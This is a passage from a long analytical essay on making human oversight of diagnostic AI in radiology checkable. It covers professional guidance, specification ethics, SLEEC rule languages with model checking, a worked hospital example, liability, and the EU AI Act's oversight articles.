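Several organisations have written guidance of roughly the kind that Smith, Downer and Ives wanted, although each wrote for its own country or profession. In its AI Clinical Use Guide, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advises clinicians, before using a tool, to review the evidence for it, ask the developer about the training data and check that their organisation has authorised it. While using it, they should check each output, ideally before the patient leaves, and correct any errors. Afterwards they should label the records, report problems and watch for updates that change what the tool does.

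Some of these steps, such as reading the instructions, suit an individual, but others don't. The Commission tells clinicians to "ensure all AI outputs are continually monitored over time", which no radiologist could do between patients. In a hospital with 200 clinicians, all of them might ask the developer the same question about training data, or each might assume that someone else had asked.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives most of this work to departments. Each should make a named person responsible for monitoring, track how often staff disagree with the software, and train staff, ideally on simulated cases, to recognise when to override it.

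The American College of Radiology (2026) approved its first recommendations on imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They too are largely about what practices should do, but they also define who should use the software. A "qualified end-user" is a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without the AI and has training in the particular model. Most family doctors would not qualify, so they shouldn't act on the software's marking before a radiologist has seen the film.

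Four requirements show how far this guidance has come:

- **Escalation.** The Australian Commission tells clinicians to "escalate any identified risk, near miss or actual harm to patients immediately".
- **Inventory.** The Royal College of Radiologists sets out a legal requirement, in force since October 2024, to list all software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The list must give the company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which the provider installed the product and that version.
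- **Qualified users.** The American College of Radiology recommends that only qualified end-users who can accurately judge the output use the technology.
- **Involvement.** In guidance from 2021, the UK's Society of Radiographers wrote that radiographers "must be involved in the co-construction and development of AI", as quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *SoR releases radiography AI guidance*.

| Part | Escalation | Inventory | Qualified users | Involvement |
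|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person bound | The clinician | The healthcare provider | The user, overseen by the practice | Unclear: radiographers or developers |
| Trigger | A risk, near miss or harm that someone has identified | Having such software in use | Any use of the software | None |
| Act | Report it internally and contact the patient | Record five facts about each product | Don't use it unless qualified | "Be involved" |
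| Time limit | "Immediately" | None for updating the list | Before use | None |
| Exceptions | None | Software for other kinds of image | A reasoned departure | None |
| Evidence | None named, though an incident report would serve | The inventory | Licence and training log | None |
| Consequence of breach | None of its own | A breach of the regulations | None of its own | None |

The inventory comes closest to passing. An inspector could compare the list with the software on the hospital's computers in an afternoon. But the duty to keep it falls on the provider, not the clinician, and a provider could keep a perfect inventory while its clinicians looked at each film for only three seconds.

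The escalation duty is the best of the duties that bind clinicians personally, and it meets every test except those for evidence and consequence. Like the General Medical Council's duty to report incidents, it does not address errors that nobody notices.

The sentence on involvement fails every part of the test. The rule on qualified users passes in part, because a clerk can check a licence and a training log but not whether someone can "accurately assess" an output. The American College of Radiology states that its documents are not meant to establish a legal standard of care. Practices still have an incentive to comply, since those that follow the recommendations can earn a special designation, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*.

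Every new duty also takes time. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that 37% of radiology departments say AI has increased their workload, and 56% say it has made no difference. In a joint statement published in February 2026, the Society of Radiographers and two other professional bodies asked for regulation to include protected time. Without protected time, a radiologist who has to document every disagreement with the software has a reason to disagree less often.

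The thresholds that Smith, Downer and Ives asked for are still mostly missing. The Australian Commission tells clinicians to "investigate further" if an output contradicts their clinical intuition, and the Royal College of Radiologists leaves it to training to cover when to override the software. A radiologist who sees nothing abnormal on a film that the software has marked still can't look up whether to call a second reader, order a CT or sign the report.

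## How a principle is turned into a duty

Medical ethicists use a method called specification to turn a principle, such as "a clinician must oversee the AI", into an instruction that a radiologist could look up. Researchers who design care robots have since made it a procedure with fixed steps, and a computer can check the resulting rules for contradictions.

### Specification

The simplest way to use a principle is to apply it to the facts and deduce a conclusion. For example, if clinicians must oversee AI and the X-ray software is AI, then the radiologist must oversee the software. This conclusion is no more definite than the principle.

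Deduction also fails when principles conflict. Many philosophers then weigh (or "balance") the principles, deciding which matters more in the case at hand. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that it takes good judgement to see which should take priority. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes the philosopher Henry Richardson's objection that intuitive weighing is arbitrary and lacks rational grounding. For example, one radiologist on a night shift might put shortening a patient's wait above taking more time over the film, while a colleague might do the reverse, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

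In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), Richardson proposed changing the norm instead. Specifying a norm means narrowing it by adding clauses about who must do what, when, where, why, how and to whom. Furlan lists three conditions for this. Anything that fully satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the broader one. The added clauses must contribute substance, not just an exception. They must also be relevant to the original norm.

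Tom Beauchamp and James Childress brought the method into medical ethics. Their textbook made four principles standard in the field: respect for autonomy, doing good, not doing harm, and justice. In the early editions they weighed these principles against each other. They later adopted specification, though they still weigh any conflicts it leaves unresolved. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), which defends weighing, includes one of Beauchamp's specifications, for a case in which parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs. Beauchamp narrows the norm of respecting parents' refusals so that it no longer covers abuse, neglect or a violation of the child's rights, which removes the conflict for anyone who agrees that this refusal is neglect.

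Richardson's first condition is stricter than it looks. He questioned Beauchamp and Childress's suggestion that "follow the patient's advance directive" specifies respect for autonomy. A patient may change their mind about the treatment requested in the directive but never amend it. A doctor who then follows the directive isn't respecting the patient's autonomy.

The rule "record your own finding before opening the AI's" fails in the same way, because a clinician can obey it by glancing at the film and writing "normal". A true specification of oversight would be closer to "examine the whole film and reach your own view before opening the AI's output", but no clerk could check that. So most checkable duties on clinicians are stand-ins for the principle rather than specifications in Richardson's strict sense, and each needs a separate argument that people who obey it will usually also do what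 the principle requires. For the recording rule, that argument depends on whether reading the film first improves accuracy, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Choosing between rival specifications

One principle can also lead to several different duties. The invented X-ray hospital could turn "a clinician must oversee the AI" into any of these:

- The radiologist records a finding before opening the AI's output.
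- The radiologist reads the film with the output alongside and writes a reason for accepting or rejecting it.
- A senior colleague rereads a random tenth of the reports each month.

All three tell someone what to do. Furlan argues that supporters of specification have not shown how to compare such rivals and may have to rank the principles first, which would reintroduce weighing.

Richardson's reply is a test of coherence. In *Moral Reasoning*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he rejects the assumption that only a third, higher principle can settle a conflict between two others. He follows John Rawls, who held that people can sometimes correct a particular judgement to fit a principle and sometimes correct the principle to fit the judgement. A norm is justified by how well it and everything else they accept support one another, so the best specification is the one that fits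 best with their other commitments.

Suppose the hospital already accepts that a signature vouches for the reading, that patients with suspicious films should not wait, and that errors should be found before they do harm. Monthly rereading would often fail to meet the last of these, because a patient with a missed tumour could wait weeks for the reread, and nine in ten would never get one. Written reasons take little time, but the radiologist writes them after seeing the software's answer, so they are weak evidence of an independent reading. Recording a reading before seeing that answer gives the signature some support and takes only seconds on a simple film, so it is the best of the three options.

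But its advantage is small. A hospital with a longer queue and fewer radiologists could prefer written reasons without contradicting itself. The coherence test eliminates poor candidates well, but it can still leave two hospitals with different duties that are equally well justified.

*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* raises a different objection, that a finished rule hides the reasons behind it. One of Richardson's examples concerns parents who want doctors to stop feeding a severely malformed newborn. He narrows the norm against killing so that it depends partly on whether the child could ever become self-conscious. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* objects that he gives almost no argument for this, and that anyone who just looks up the rule will never see which considerations it sacrificed. Weighing keeps those considerations visible, because people have to name them every time.

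This is a fair criticism of a rulebook about dying newborns. It is weaker for chest X-rays, because reading them is repetitive enough to suit rules and the department can write the reasons next to the rule.

### From a principle to a rule about curtains

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) builds a five-stage procedure on Richardson's idea. The procedure is meant to produce rules for machines that respect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. The paper's example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home.

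First, the people with a stake in the dressing robot, such as users, carers, lawyers and engineers, list the principles that matter. These include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.

Next they find a proxy for each principle, something definite that can stand in for it. Assent is a proxy for autonomy. They match each proxy to what the robot can do, because a rule about facial expressions is useless if the robot can't recognise them. This robot has voice recognition, so it can take instructions, and a preliminary rule is that it opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

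The third stage is to look for concerns, which are points where the rule could undermine another norm. For example, following the rule may leave a user who is getting dressed visible from the street.

The fourth stage deals with the conflict, here between autonomy and privacy. The group decides which matters more in this setting and writes a defeater, an "unless" clause that says when the rule gives way and what replaces it. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. (Richardson would not count a bare exception as a specification, but a defeater adds a reason and a replacement act.)

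Finally, they record how the new rule affects each principle and look for new concerns. A refusal could badly upset the user, so they add another defeater that has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. They repeat the last three stages until further changes no longer make them more confident in the rule.

The record of effects partly answers the complaint about hidden reasons. Townsend and colleagues mark the first defeater as good for privacy and explanation but bad for autonomy and the user's state of mind, so anyone who inherits the rule can see its drawbacks.

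They write that applying a principle always takes judgement, and that no one can list every exception. Under the curtain rule, for example, a confused person who shouts for the curtains to be opened may be mortified an hour later. A carer might have suggested switching off the light first, but whether anyone thinks of that depends on who is at the meeting.

### A language for rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) extends this into a process that covers a machine's whole development. The developers list the machine's capabilities, draw up rules by a procedure like Townsend's, check the rules for faults, build them into the machine, and verify that the finished design obeys them. Problems at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If a stage still can't be completed, the project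 stops, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome. A hospital following the same rule would leave diagnostic software switched off until it had workable duties for the people using it.

The rules have a fixed form:

*when* [trigger] *and* [condition] *then* [response] *within* [time limit] *unless* [exception] *then* [replacement]

The trigger is an event, and the condition is something the machine can measure at that moment. The condition, the time limit and the "unless" part are optional. If an exception applies and has no replacement, the rule lapses.

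The running example is a robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its designers developed it with users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help in an emergency. One of its rules is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater".

When a rule has several exceptions in a row, their order matters. For Calinescu and colleagues, the outermost exception that is true decides what happens. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) builds such rules into robot software with a slightly different formula, in which a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones are also true.

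Hospital policies contain the same ambiguity. For example, a policy might say "record your finding first, unless the patient is collapsing, in which case look at the AI's output, unless you are a trainee, in which case call a senior colleague". If a trainee has a film from a stable patient, Calinescu's reading requires the trainee to call a senior colleague, while Casadei's requires only that the trainee record a finding.

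### Two ways to check a set of rules

People with different expertise write the rules, so the rules often conflict without any of the writers noticing. Calinescu and colleagues describe two kinds of automatic check.

One kind of check compares rules in pairs. A program translates each rule into a mathematical description of events and clock ticks. A model checker then works through the possible sequences of events to find conflicts, where no machine could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

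The robot's rules conflict in this way. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If a person is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for a set time. The paper sets this ban at four minutes in the list of rules and three in the discussion of how to fix them, but the rules conflict with either figure. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds half a minute later. The robot must call by two and a half minutes after the fall, but the ban is still in force then.

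Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute, so the robot always has at least a minute left to make the call and the rules are compatible. This isn't a very good repair, because the robot may still stand by for up to a minute in a burning kitchen, and a person's refusal of help after a fall is protected for only a minute. An exception for smoke would be better, since refusing an ambulance doesn't mean refusing the fire brigade. Their description of how to build the rules into the robot does give the smoke alarm priority, but the corrected rule doesn't mention it.

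The other kind of check covers all the rules together. A program translates them into logic, along with what must never happen and what must stay possible. A solver then searches for courses of events that obey every rule. The rules are insufficient if any of these courses includes something that must never happen, and over-restrictive if something that must stay possible occurs in none of them.

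This check revealed a worse fault in the rule about falls. An unconscious person can't assent, so under the original rule the robot would never call for help for the people who need it most. The revised rule bans the call only when the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore now has to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the person answers.

After these repairs, another tool tests a model of the robot against the rules. In one faulty design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it attended to a fall. The tool produced the sequence of events in which five minutes passed before the call, one minute more than the rule allows.

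### A worked example in the X-ray hospital

Researchers designed SLEEC rules for machines, so applying them to clinicians extends the method. Even in diagnosis, the closest related work applies to machines. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) draws on 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease to list what anyone who suspects a given disease should check, and uses the lists to test the reasoning of language models. The example in this section uses the invented X-ray hospital, and its rules and time limits are also invented.

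The principle here is human oversight, and the proxy is a finding that the radiologist records before seeing the software's. That finding stands in for independent judgement, much as assent stands in for autonomy. The next step for a robot is to list its sensors, and the equivalent for the hospital is to check what its reporting system can do. The system has to hide the AI's output until the radiologist has saved a finding, and log when the radiologist opens the film, saves the finding and opens the output. If it can't do both, the hospital needs a different system or a different rule.

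The preliminary rule is "record your own finding before opening the AI's, within 15 minutes". Opening a film triggers the rule. Fifteen minutes is generous for a chest X-ray, but it leaves time for phone calls and comparison with old films. The rule applies to every film, including those the software classes as normal, which the Australian line about alerts did not cover.

A SLEEC rule cannot express "before", so the duty becomes two rules. The recording rule requires the radiologist to save a finding within 15 minutes, and the hiding rule requires the reporting system to hide the AI's output until the finding is saved.

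Next come the concerns. Chest software can also detect a collapsed lung, which can kill within hours, and a patient's safety shouldn't depend on how long someone spends on the rest of the film. The hospital therefore adds a flag rule: "review an urgent AI flag within 5 minutes". On a Monday morning, the rules might meet like this:

| Time | What happens | Recording and hiding rules | Flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
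| 10:00 | The radiologist opens a film that has just arrived | Finding due by 10:15; AI output closed | Not yet triggered |
| 10:01 | The software raises an urgent flag | AI output still closed | Review due by 10:06 |
| 10:06 | The radiologist is still comparing the film with last year's | Opening the output is forbidden | Opening the output is required |
| 10:12 | The radiologist saves a finding | Obeyed | Broken since 10:06 |

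At 10:06 the radiologist has to break a rule. A model checker that compared the rules in pairs would probably have missed this, because a radiologist who always saved a finding within five minutes could obey all of them. The flag rule effectively cuts the reading time from fifteen minutes to five for the patients who may be most ill. The check on the whole set would find the problem only if someone had listed "a radiologist can spend 15 minutes on a difficult film" among the things that must stay possible.

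The repair is a defeater on the hiding rule. If there is an urgent flag, the system shows the output straight away. The radiologist opens it by 10:06, phones the X-ray room to stop the patient from going home, and still owes a finding by 10:15. The system marks that finding as one made after seeing the AI's output. In the formal language the rules now look like this:

| Rule | Who must comply | Text |
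|---|---|---|
| Recording | Radiologist | when FilmOpened then RecordFinding within 15 minutes |
| Hiding | Reporting system | when OutputRequested then ShowOutput unless (not findingRecorded) then HideOutput unless urgentFlag then ShowOutput |
| Flag | Radiologist | when UrgentFlag then ReviewFlag within 5 minutes |
| Marking | Reporting system | when ShowOutput and (not findingRecorded) then MarkAISeenFirst |

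The procedure then calls for another round of concerns, and there are at least three.

An exception can defeat its rule if it applies too often. If the software flagged a third of films as urgent, radiologists would read a third of films with the AI's answer in front of them. The marks let the head of department count how often this happens and ask the manufacturer for a stricter setting.

The order of the queue also reveals the software's result, because a radiologist who opens the first film of the morning can guess that the software marked it. The radiologist's recorded finding is therefore least independent of the software on the films it has marked. The hospital could mix some unmarked films in near the top, but the marked ones would then wait slightly longer.

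Lastly, none of the rules covers disagreement between the radiologist and the software. They are therefore insufficient if the hospital's list of things that must never happen includes "the software marks a tumour, the radiologist sees nothing and nobody looks again". Requiring a second reader within one working day whenever the two differ would mean some 300 second readings for every 1,000 films, based on the 30% disagreement rate in the LungIMPACT trial. A narrower rule would require a second reader only when the software marks something and the radiologist sees nothing, because in the opposite case the report already sends the patient for a CT. The radiologist could then look up when a second reading is required, although the hospital would still have to find the second reader.

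SLEEC supplies four of the seven parts of a checkable duty: the trigger, the act, the time limit and the exceptions. It doesn't specify who is bound, because that is always the robot, so the table needed an extra column. Its rules also don't state a consequence for breaking them, because disciplining a robot would be pointless. The hospital must therefore decide what happens to a radiologist who saves a finding after sixteen minutes.

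Engineers can test a model of a robot against its rules before switching the robot on. Because nobody can do that with a radiologist, the hospital has to rely on timestamps and audits, perhaps as part of an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe).

### Who chooses the proxy

None of these checks can show whether the proxy was good. If the hospital replaced "record your own finding" with "move the mouse across the film", the rules would be just as consistent and the timestamps would look just as tidy. The check for insufficiency helps only with dangers someone has already listed.

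Choosing a proxy is a moral judgement, because it determines which failures the hospital will tolerate. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specification and weighing both appeal to what is good and bad for people, and so need a theory of the good, which Beauchamp and Childress don't provide. Such a theory may be too much to expect of a hospital. People with very different theories agree that a missed cancer is bad, and they can write a recording rule together. They are more likely to disagree about the second reader, whose time is taken from other patients.

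In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) discuss a care robot whose user refuses medication. They write that the people who draw up the rules make the moral choice and the robot only carries it out. They don't claim that any particular choice is correct, but they suggest that the rule-writers borrow a device from Rawls and imagine that they don't know which of the affected people they will be. In the X-ray hospital, a rule-writer might turn out to be the radiologist, the patient with the urgent flag, or a patient forty places down the queue whose tumour the software missed. A committee of radiologists and managers could easily forget that last patient.

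Furlan defends the view that morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules can capture a moral idea. Kind acts, for example, share no set of plain facts that would let someone who didn't understand kindness identify them. The same is probably true of careful readings, since no list of eye movements and keystrokes would define one. This is a strong argument against replacing the standard of care with rules. It is a weaker argument against adding a rule to the standard, because the rule would only have to catch some of the careless readings that would otherwise go unnoticed.

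### When practice goes another way

A hospital can also adopt a working arrangement that seems to ignore the principle. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case from breast screening in Denmark, which invites women aged 50 to 69. Two readers judge each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and if they disagree, a consensus conference gives it a third reading. The region around Copenhagen tested software as the first reader. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 and replaces the first radiologist when the score is 42 or lower.

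Jensen and Bjerring compare this with three conditions they find throughout the research and policy on medical AI: it should respect the autonomy of patients and doctors, clinicians should be able to monitor and challenge its output, and it should never have final authority. They argue that Danish practice makes all three hard to meet. The human reader can't question the software's verdict because the system doesn't show it, and can't set it aside because any disagreement triggers the conference. The software's verdict counts as much as a radiologist's. The women have a five-minute appointment and no chance to discuss any of this.

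The Danish health authorities nevertheless treat the arrangement as good care, and Jensen and Bjerring offer two reasons. There aren't enough radiologists, and waiting for a possible cancer diagnosis is frightening, so a faster answer itself helps patients. They think the second reason explains why practice differs between fields. When the decision is about preventing sudden cardiac death, patients want a doctor who will take responsibility for it and talk it through with them. Jensen and Bjerring conclude that the three conditions can't be a universal standard.

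Jensen and Bjerring relied on policy documents and press reports, and did not interview radiologists or the women who were screened. The documents show that regional authorities accept the practice, which doesn't mean they are right to. Authorities that are short of radiologists have an obvious motive to accept it. The argument about fear also needs figures on waiting times, which Jensen and Bjerring don't give. In LungIMPACT, faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis.

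The practice also probably doesn't break the conditions as badly as they suggest. People settle disagreements between the software and the radiologist at the conference, and a radiologist still reads the film when the software flags nothing. The software can force another look but, unlike a filter, it can't clear a woman by itself.

The Danish arrangement seems to be a competing specification of the oversight principle rather than a rejection of it. One way to oversee software is to inspect its output and challenge it. Another is to judge the same film independently and compare the answers. The Danish regions chose the second way, as did the X-ray hospital when it made radiologists record a finding first. The Danish version is more reliable than the hospital's because the human reader never sees the software's output, so independence doesn't depend on the reader following a rule.

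## The view that the duties belong with hospitals and manufacturers

Supporters of a third view hold that a duty should fall on whoever can control the risk, usually the hospital that installs the software or the company that makes it. They would handle most duties through the way the organisation sets up the software, as the Danish regions did with independent reading.

### Control and blame

A duty protects patients only if whoever owes it can do something about the danger. A radiologist can look more carefully at a film but can't choose the product, adjust its threshold, postpone an update or hire a colleague. The hospital and the manufacturer can do these things, and each correct decision they make benefits every later patient, whereas a radiologist has to get every film right individually, even when tired. An inspector can also check a hospital's few settings more easily than its tens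 of thousands of readings.

If duties don't fall on whoever has control, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator absorbs the blame and the machine is protected. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot cut out, and the crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude because the automation usually did it, stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame went to the pilots, and less to the automation.

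The equivalent term in medicine is "liability sink", meaning a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the power to prevent it. The doctors' indemnity organisation Medical Protection used the term in its June 2026 report *Closing the AI liability gap*. In a passage that Pulse quotes, the report warns that doctors may face a negligence claim if they reject a correct output and are the obvious people to sue if they follow a wrong one.

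Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a legal claim if the software was right. Accepting is easier for the doctor, even if the doctor's own judgement is better.

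This is mostly a worry about the future, since the General Medical Council has so far received few complaints about AI. Medical Protection also has a financial interest in moving liability elsewhere. But the argument about control depends on what a doctor could have prevented, not on how many doctors patients have sued.

### What one clinician can't see

Software's performance can drift even when nobody changes the software. Besides new patients and scanners, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in how common a disease is and in the data from other computer systems as causes.

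A rough calculation shows why a radiologist would struggle to notice drift. In the LungIMPACT trial, the software classed the films of about a tenth of the people with lung cancer as normal, and there was about one cancer for every 170 films. Suppose drift doubled the software's miss rate to a fifth. A radiologist who reads 5,000 films a year would see about 30 cancers, of which the software would miss three before the drift and six after it. Even without drift, chance would produce six or more misses in about one year in twelve. The radiologist would also learn of many misses months later or never, because other doctors receive the biopsy results. Across the trial's five hospital trusts, however, misses would rise from 55 to about 110, an increase that would be hard for anyone counting them to overlook.

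Training data present a similar problem. If the manufacturer used few films from portable X-ray machines, the software may do badly on patients too ill to leave their beds, but nothing on the screen shows this. Baydili and colleagues therefore object to making the endoscopist solely responsible for software whose training data and updates the endoscopist does not control. They want developers to define the software's use and test updates, hospitals to evaluate it locally and monitor it, and clinicians to interpret each output for the patient in front of them. Patients would probably not accept leaving the clinician out, since 92.3% in a survey cited by Baydili and colleagues considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary.

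The law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that most clinicians have neither the expertise nor the time to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). More training and shorter lists would ease both shortages, but one radiologist still could not detect the drift in the example, because one person's films contain too few cancers.

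Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a broader attack in a viewpoint that The Lancet published on 6 June 2026. In the summary that Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, reproduces, they describe human-in-the-loop review as "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale.
- Review by a single, supposedly neutral person misses intersectional harms, which fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.
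- Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

The point about intersectional harms is the strongest argument against placing the duties on individual clinicians. Software might perform acceptably for women overall and for Black patients overall but badly for older Black women. A radiologist might see only a few such patients in a month, so even a careful reader with plenty of time could miss the pattern. The point about scale has more to do with why an error matters than with why reviewers miss it, since a biased radiologist affects one hospital's patients and a biased product affects patients wherever it is used. It takes experiments to determine how far clinicians' working constraints stop them from catching errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have enormous patient loads, oversight that requires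 someone to be constantly available is unrealistic and may increase the risk.

They propose treating AI as one contributor to a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. The discussion would take more of clinicians' already limited time. A community panel could act on patterns that no clinician sees, but only if the hospital had a duty to give it figures for each patient group. Moving liability fits the argument about control best, because an organisation that pays for errors has a reason to look for them.

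### Four conditions as duties on the hospital

In a 2026 comment in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set four conditions for a clinician's review to be worthwhile. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The three authors want organisations to provide for these conditions from a system's purchase until its retirement. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls the time condition "cognitive space", which is slightly more demanding, since a radiologist may have three minutes for a film but be interrupted by phone calls.

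These conditions are still principles, but each can become a duty for the hospital. The duties and numbers in this table are invented for the X-ray hospital. Each duty is assigned to a named post-holder so that a particular person is responsible for it.

| Condition | Person bound | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Head of training | Give nobody access to the software until they pass a test on which patients it suits and how it fails; retest within 30 days of an update | Test dates and login records |
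| Time | Rota manager | Put no more than 80 chest X-rays in a four-hour reading session, except in a declared major incident | Session lists |
| Authority | Clinical lead | Ensure that rejecting an output takes no more steps than accepting it and never needs a manager's approval | Count of steps, written policy |
| Ability to intervene | IT manager | Let the radiologist on duty switch the software off at any hour; rehearse working without it twice a year | Access settings, rehearsal log |

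The duty about time amounts to an average of three minutes per film. Because it limits the session, it binds the manager who draws up the list and leaves the radiologist free to spend thirty seconds on one film and ten minutes on another. Requiring the radiologist to keep each film open for at least three minutes would be simpler, but it would waste time on easy films, and a radiologist could comply without looking at the film. The hospital could choose the number by timing careful readings made without the software.

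The limit can delay readings when a hospital is short of staff. If 480 films arrive each day, the hospital needs six sessions, and if it has staff for only five, 80 films wait until the next day. Without a limit, radiologists make up for the same shortage by reading faster, and no manager has to decide how fast is too fast. Some delay may do less harm than it seems to, since quicker reports did not measurably shorten the time to diagnosis in LungIMPACT. A hospital would still have to move urgent films to the front.

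Authority is the hardest condition to check. An inspector can count clicks but can't easily tell whether a junior radiologist feels able to contradict software that the head of department chose and praised. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to compliance for healthcare facilities, recommends "structured override protocols" against automation bias, but these would worsen this bias if they made rejecting an output harder than accepting it.

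### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act similarly divides responsibility between the manufacturer (the "provider") and the hospital (the "deployer"), with separate articles for each.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The manufacturer can build in these safeguards or identify measures for the hospital to carry out.

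The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately.

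The duty to keep logs is easy to check, because an inspector can ask for the file from five months ago. The duty to assign oversight is much harder to check. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, which is about smaller companies generally, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart doesn't show whether the people named on it have any training.

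The two articles cover van de Sande's conditions of knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene, but neither mentions time. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include time, but Article 26 also leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, so a hospital that gave a well-trained, fully authorised radiologist 400 films in a session could argue that it had complied. The European Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, and adding a sentence about workload to those guidelines would probably help patients more than another warning about automation bias.

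As Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out, the Act does not regulate clinicians directly, and they appear only as the people the hospital assigns to oversight. They must oversee a system that the manufacturer designed and the hospital installed, under instructions they can't verify. The two articles give the radiologist some claim to training and support, but no protection if a patient sues or complains to a professional regulator. The articles could even deepen the liability sink, because the assignment names the person responsible for oversight.

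### The law in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* explains that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove most AI-based devices from the Act's scope. The EU's Medical Device Regulation contains no oversight requirement, so it was unclear whether these devices would still be subject to one. The political agreement of May 2026 did not adopt the proposal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which put the agreement into law, removed only machinery from the list of products subject to the full high-risk rules. Medical devices stayed on the list, with later dates for the rules to take effect.

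| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | The Commission proposes to take most AI-based medical devices out of the Act |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree to amend the Act without adopting that proposal |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to high-risk medical devices |
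| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for use by public authorities |

The 2027 deadline matters more to manufacturers than to hospitals. The Commission can limit Article 14 for products whose own legislation gives equal or better protection. Device law has no oversight rule, so that condition looks hard to meet unless device law changes. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals' duties are more secure than manufacturers'.

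A large exemption covers older products. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a design before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. The hospitals that use them are exempt too. A private clinic could therefore buy X-ray software in 2031 and have no duties under Article 26 if the first copy went on sale in June 2028. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old design alone even when an improvement would help patients. It ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, a category that may include many public hospitals.

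The July regulation also weakened a general duty on training. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that organisations that use AI previously had to ensure their staff understood it sufficiently, but now have to support their staff's understanding of it. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

These duties may not cover some diagnostic AI. A medical device counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale. But Toro-Tobon notes that the generative AI in family doctors' surgeries is often general-purpose and unregulated. When a doctor asks a chatbot about a rash, there may be no provider or deployer with duties under either article, so the argument about control hardly applies to this use.

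### Checking the scan or checking the system

Even where Article 14 applies, it does not settle what a person must look at. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) discuss a filter for prostate MRI scans. The software clears scans that it classifies with high confidence as showing no significant cancer, and radiologists read the rest. Their legal analysis uses no patient data, but they cite an estimate that this kind of sorting would cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

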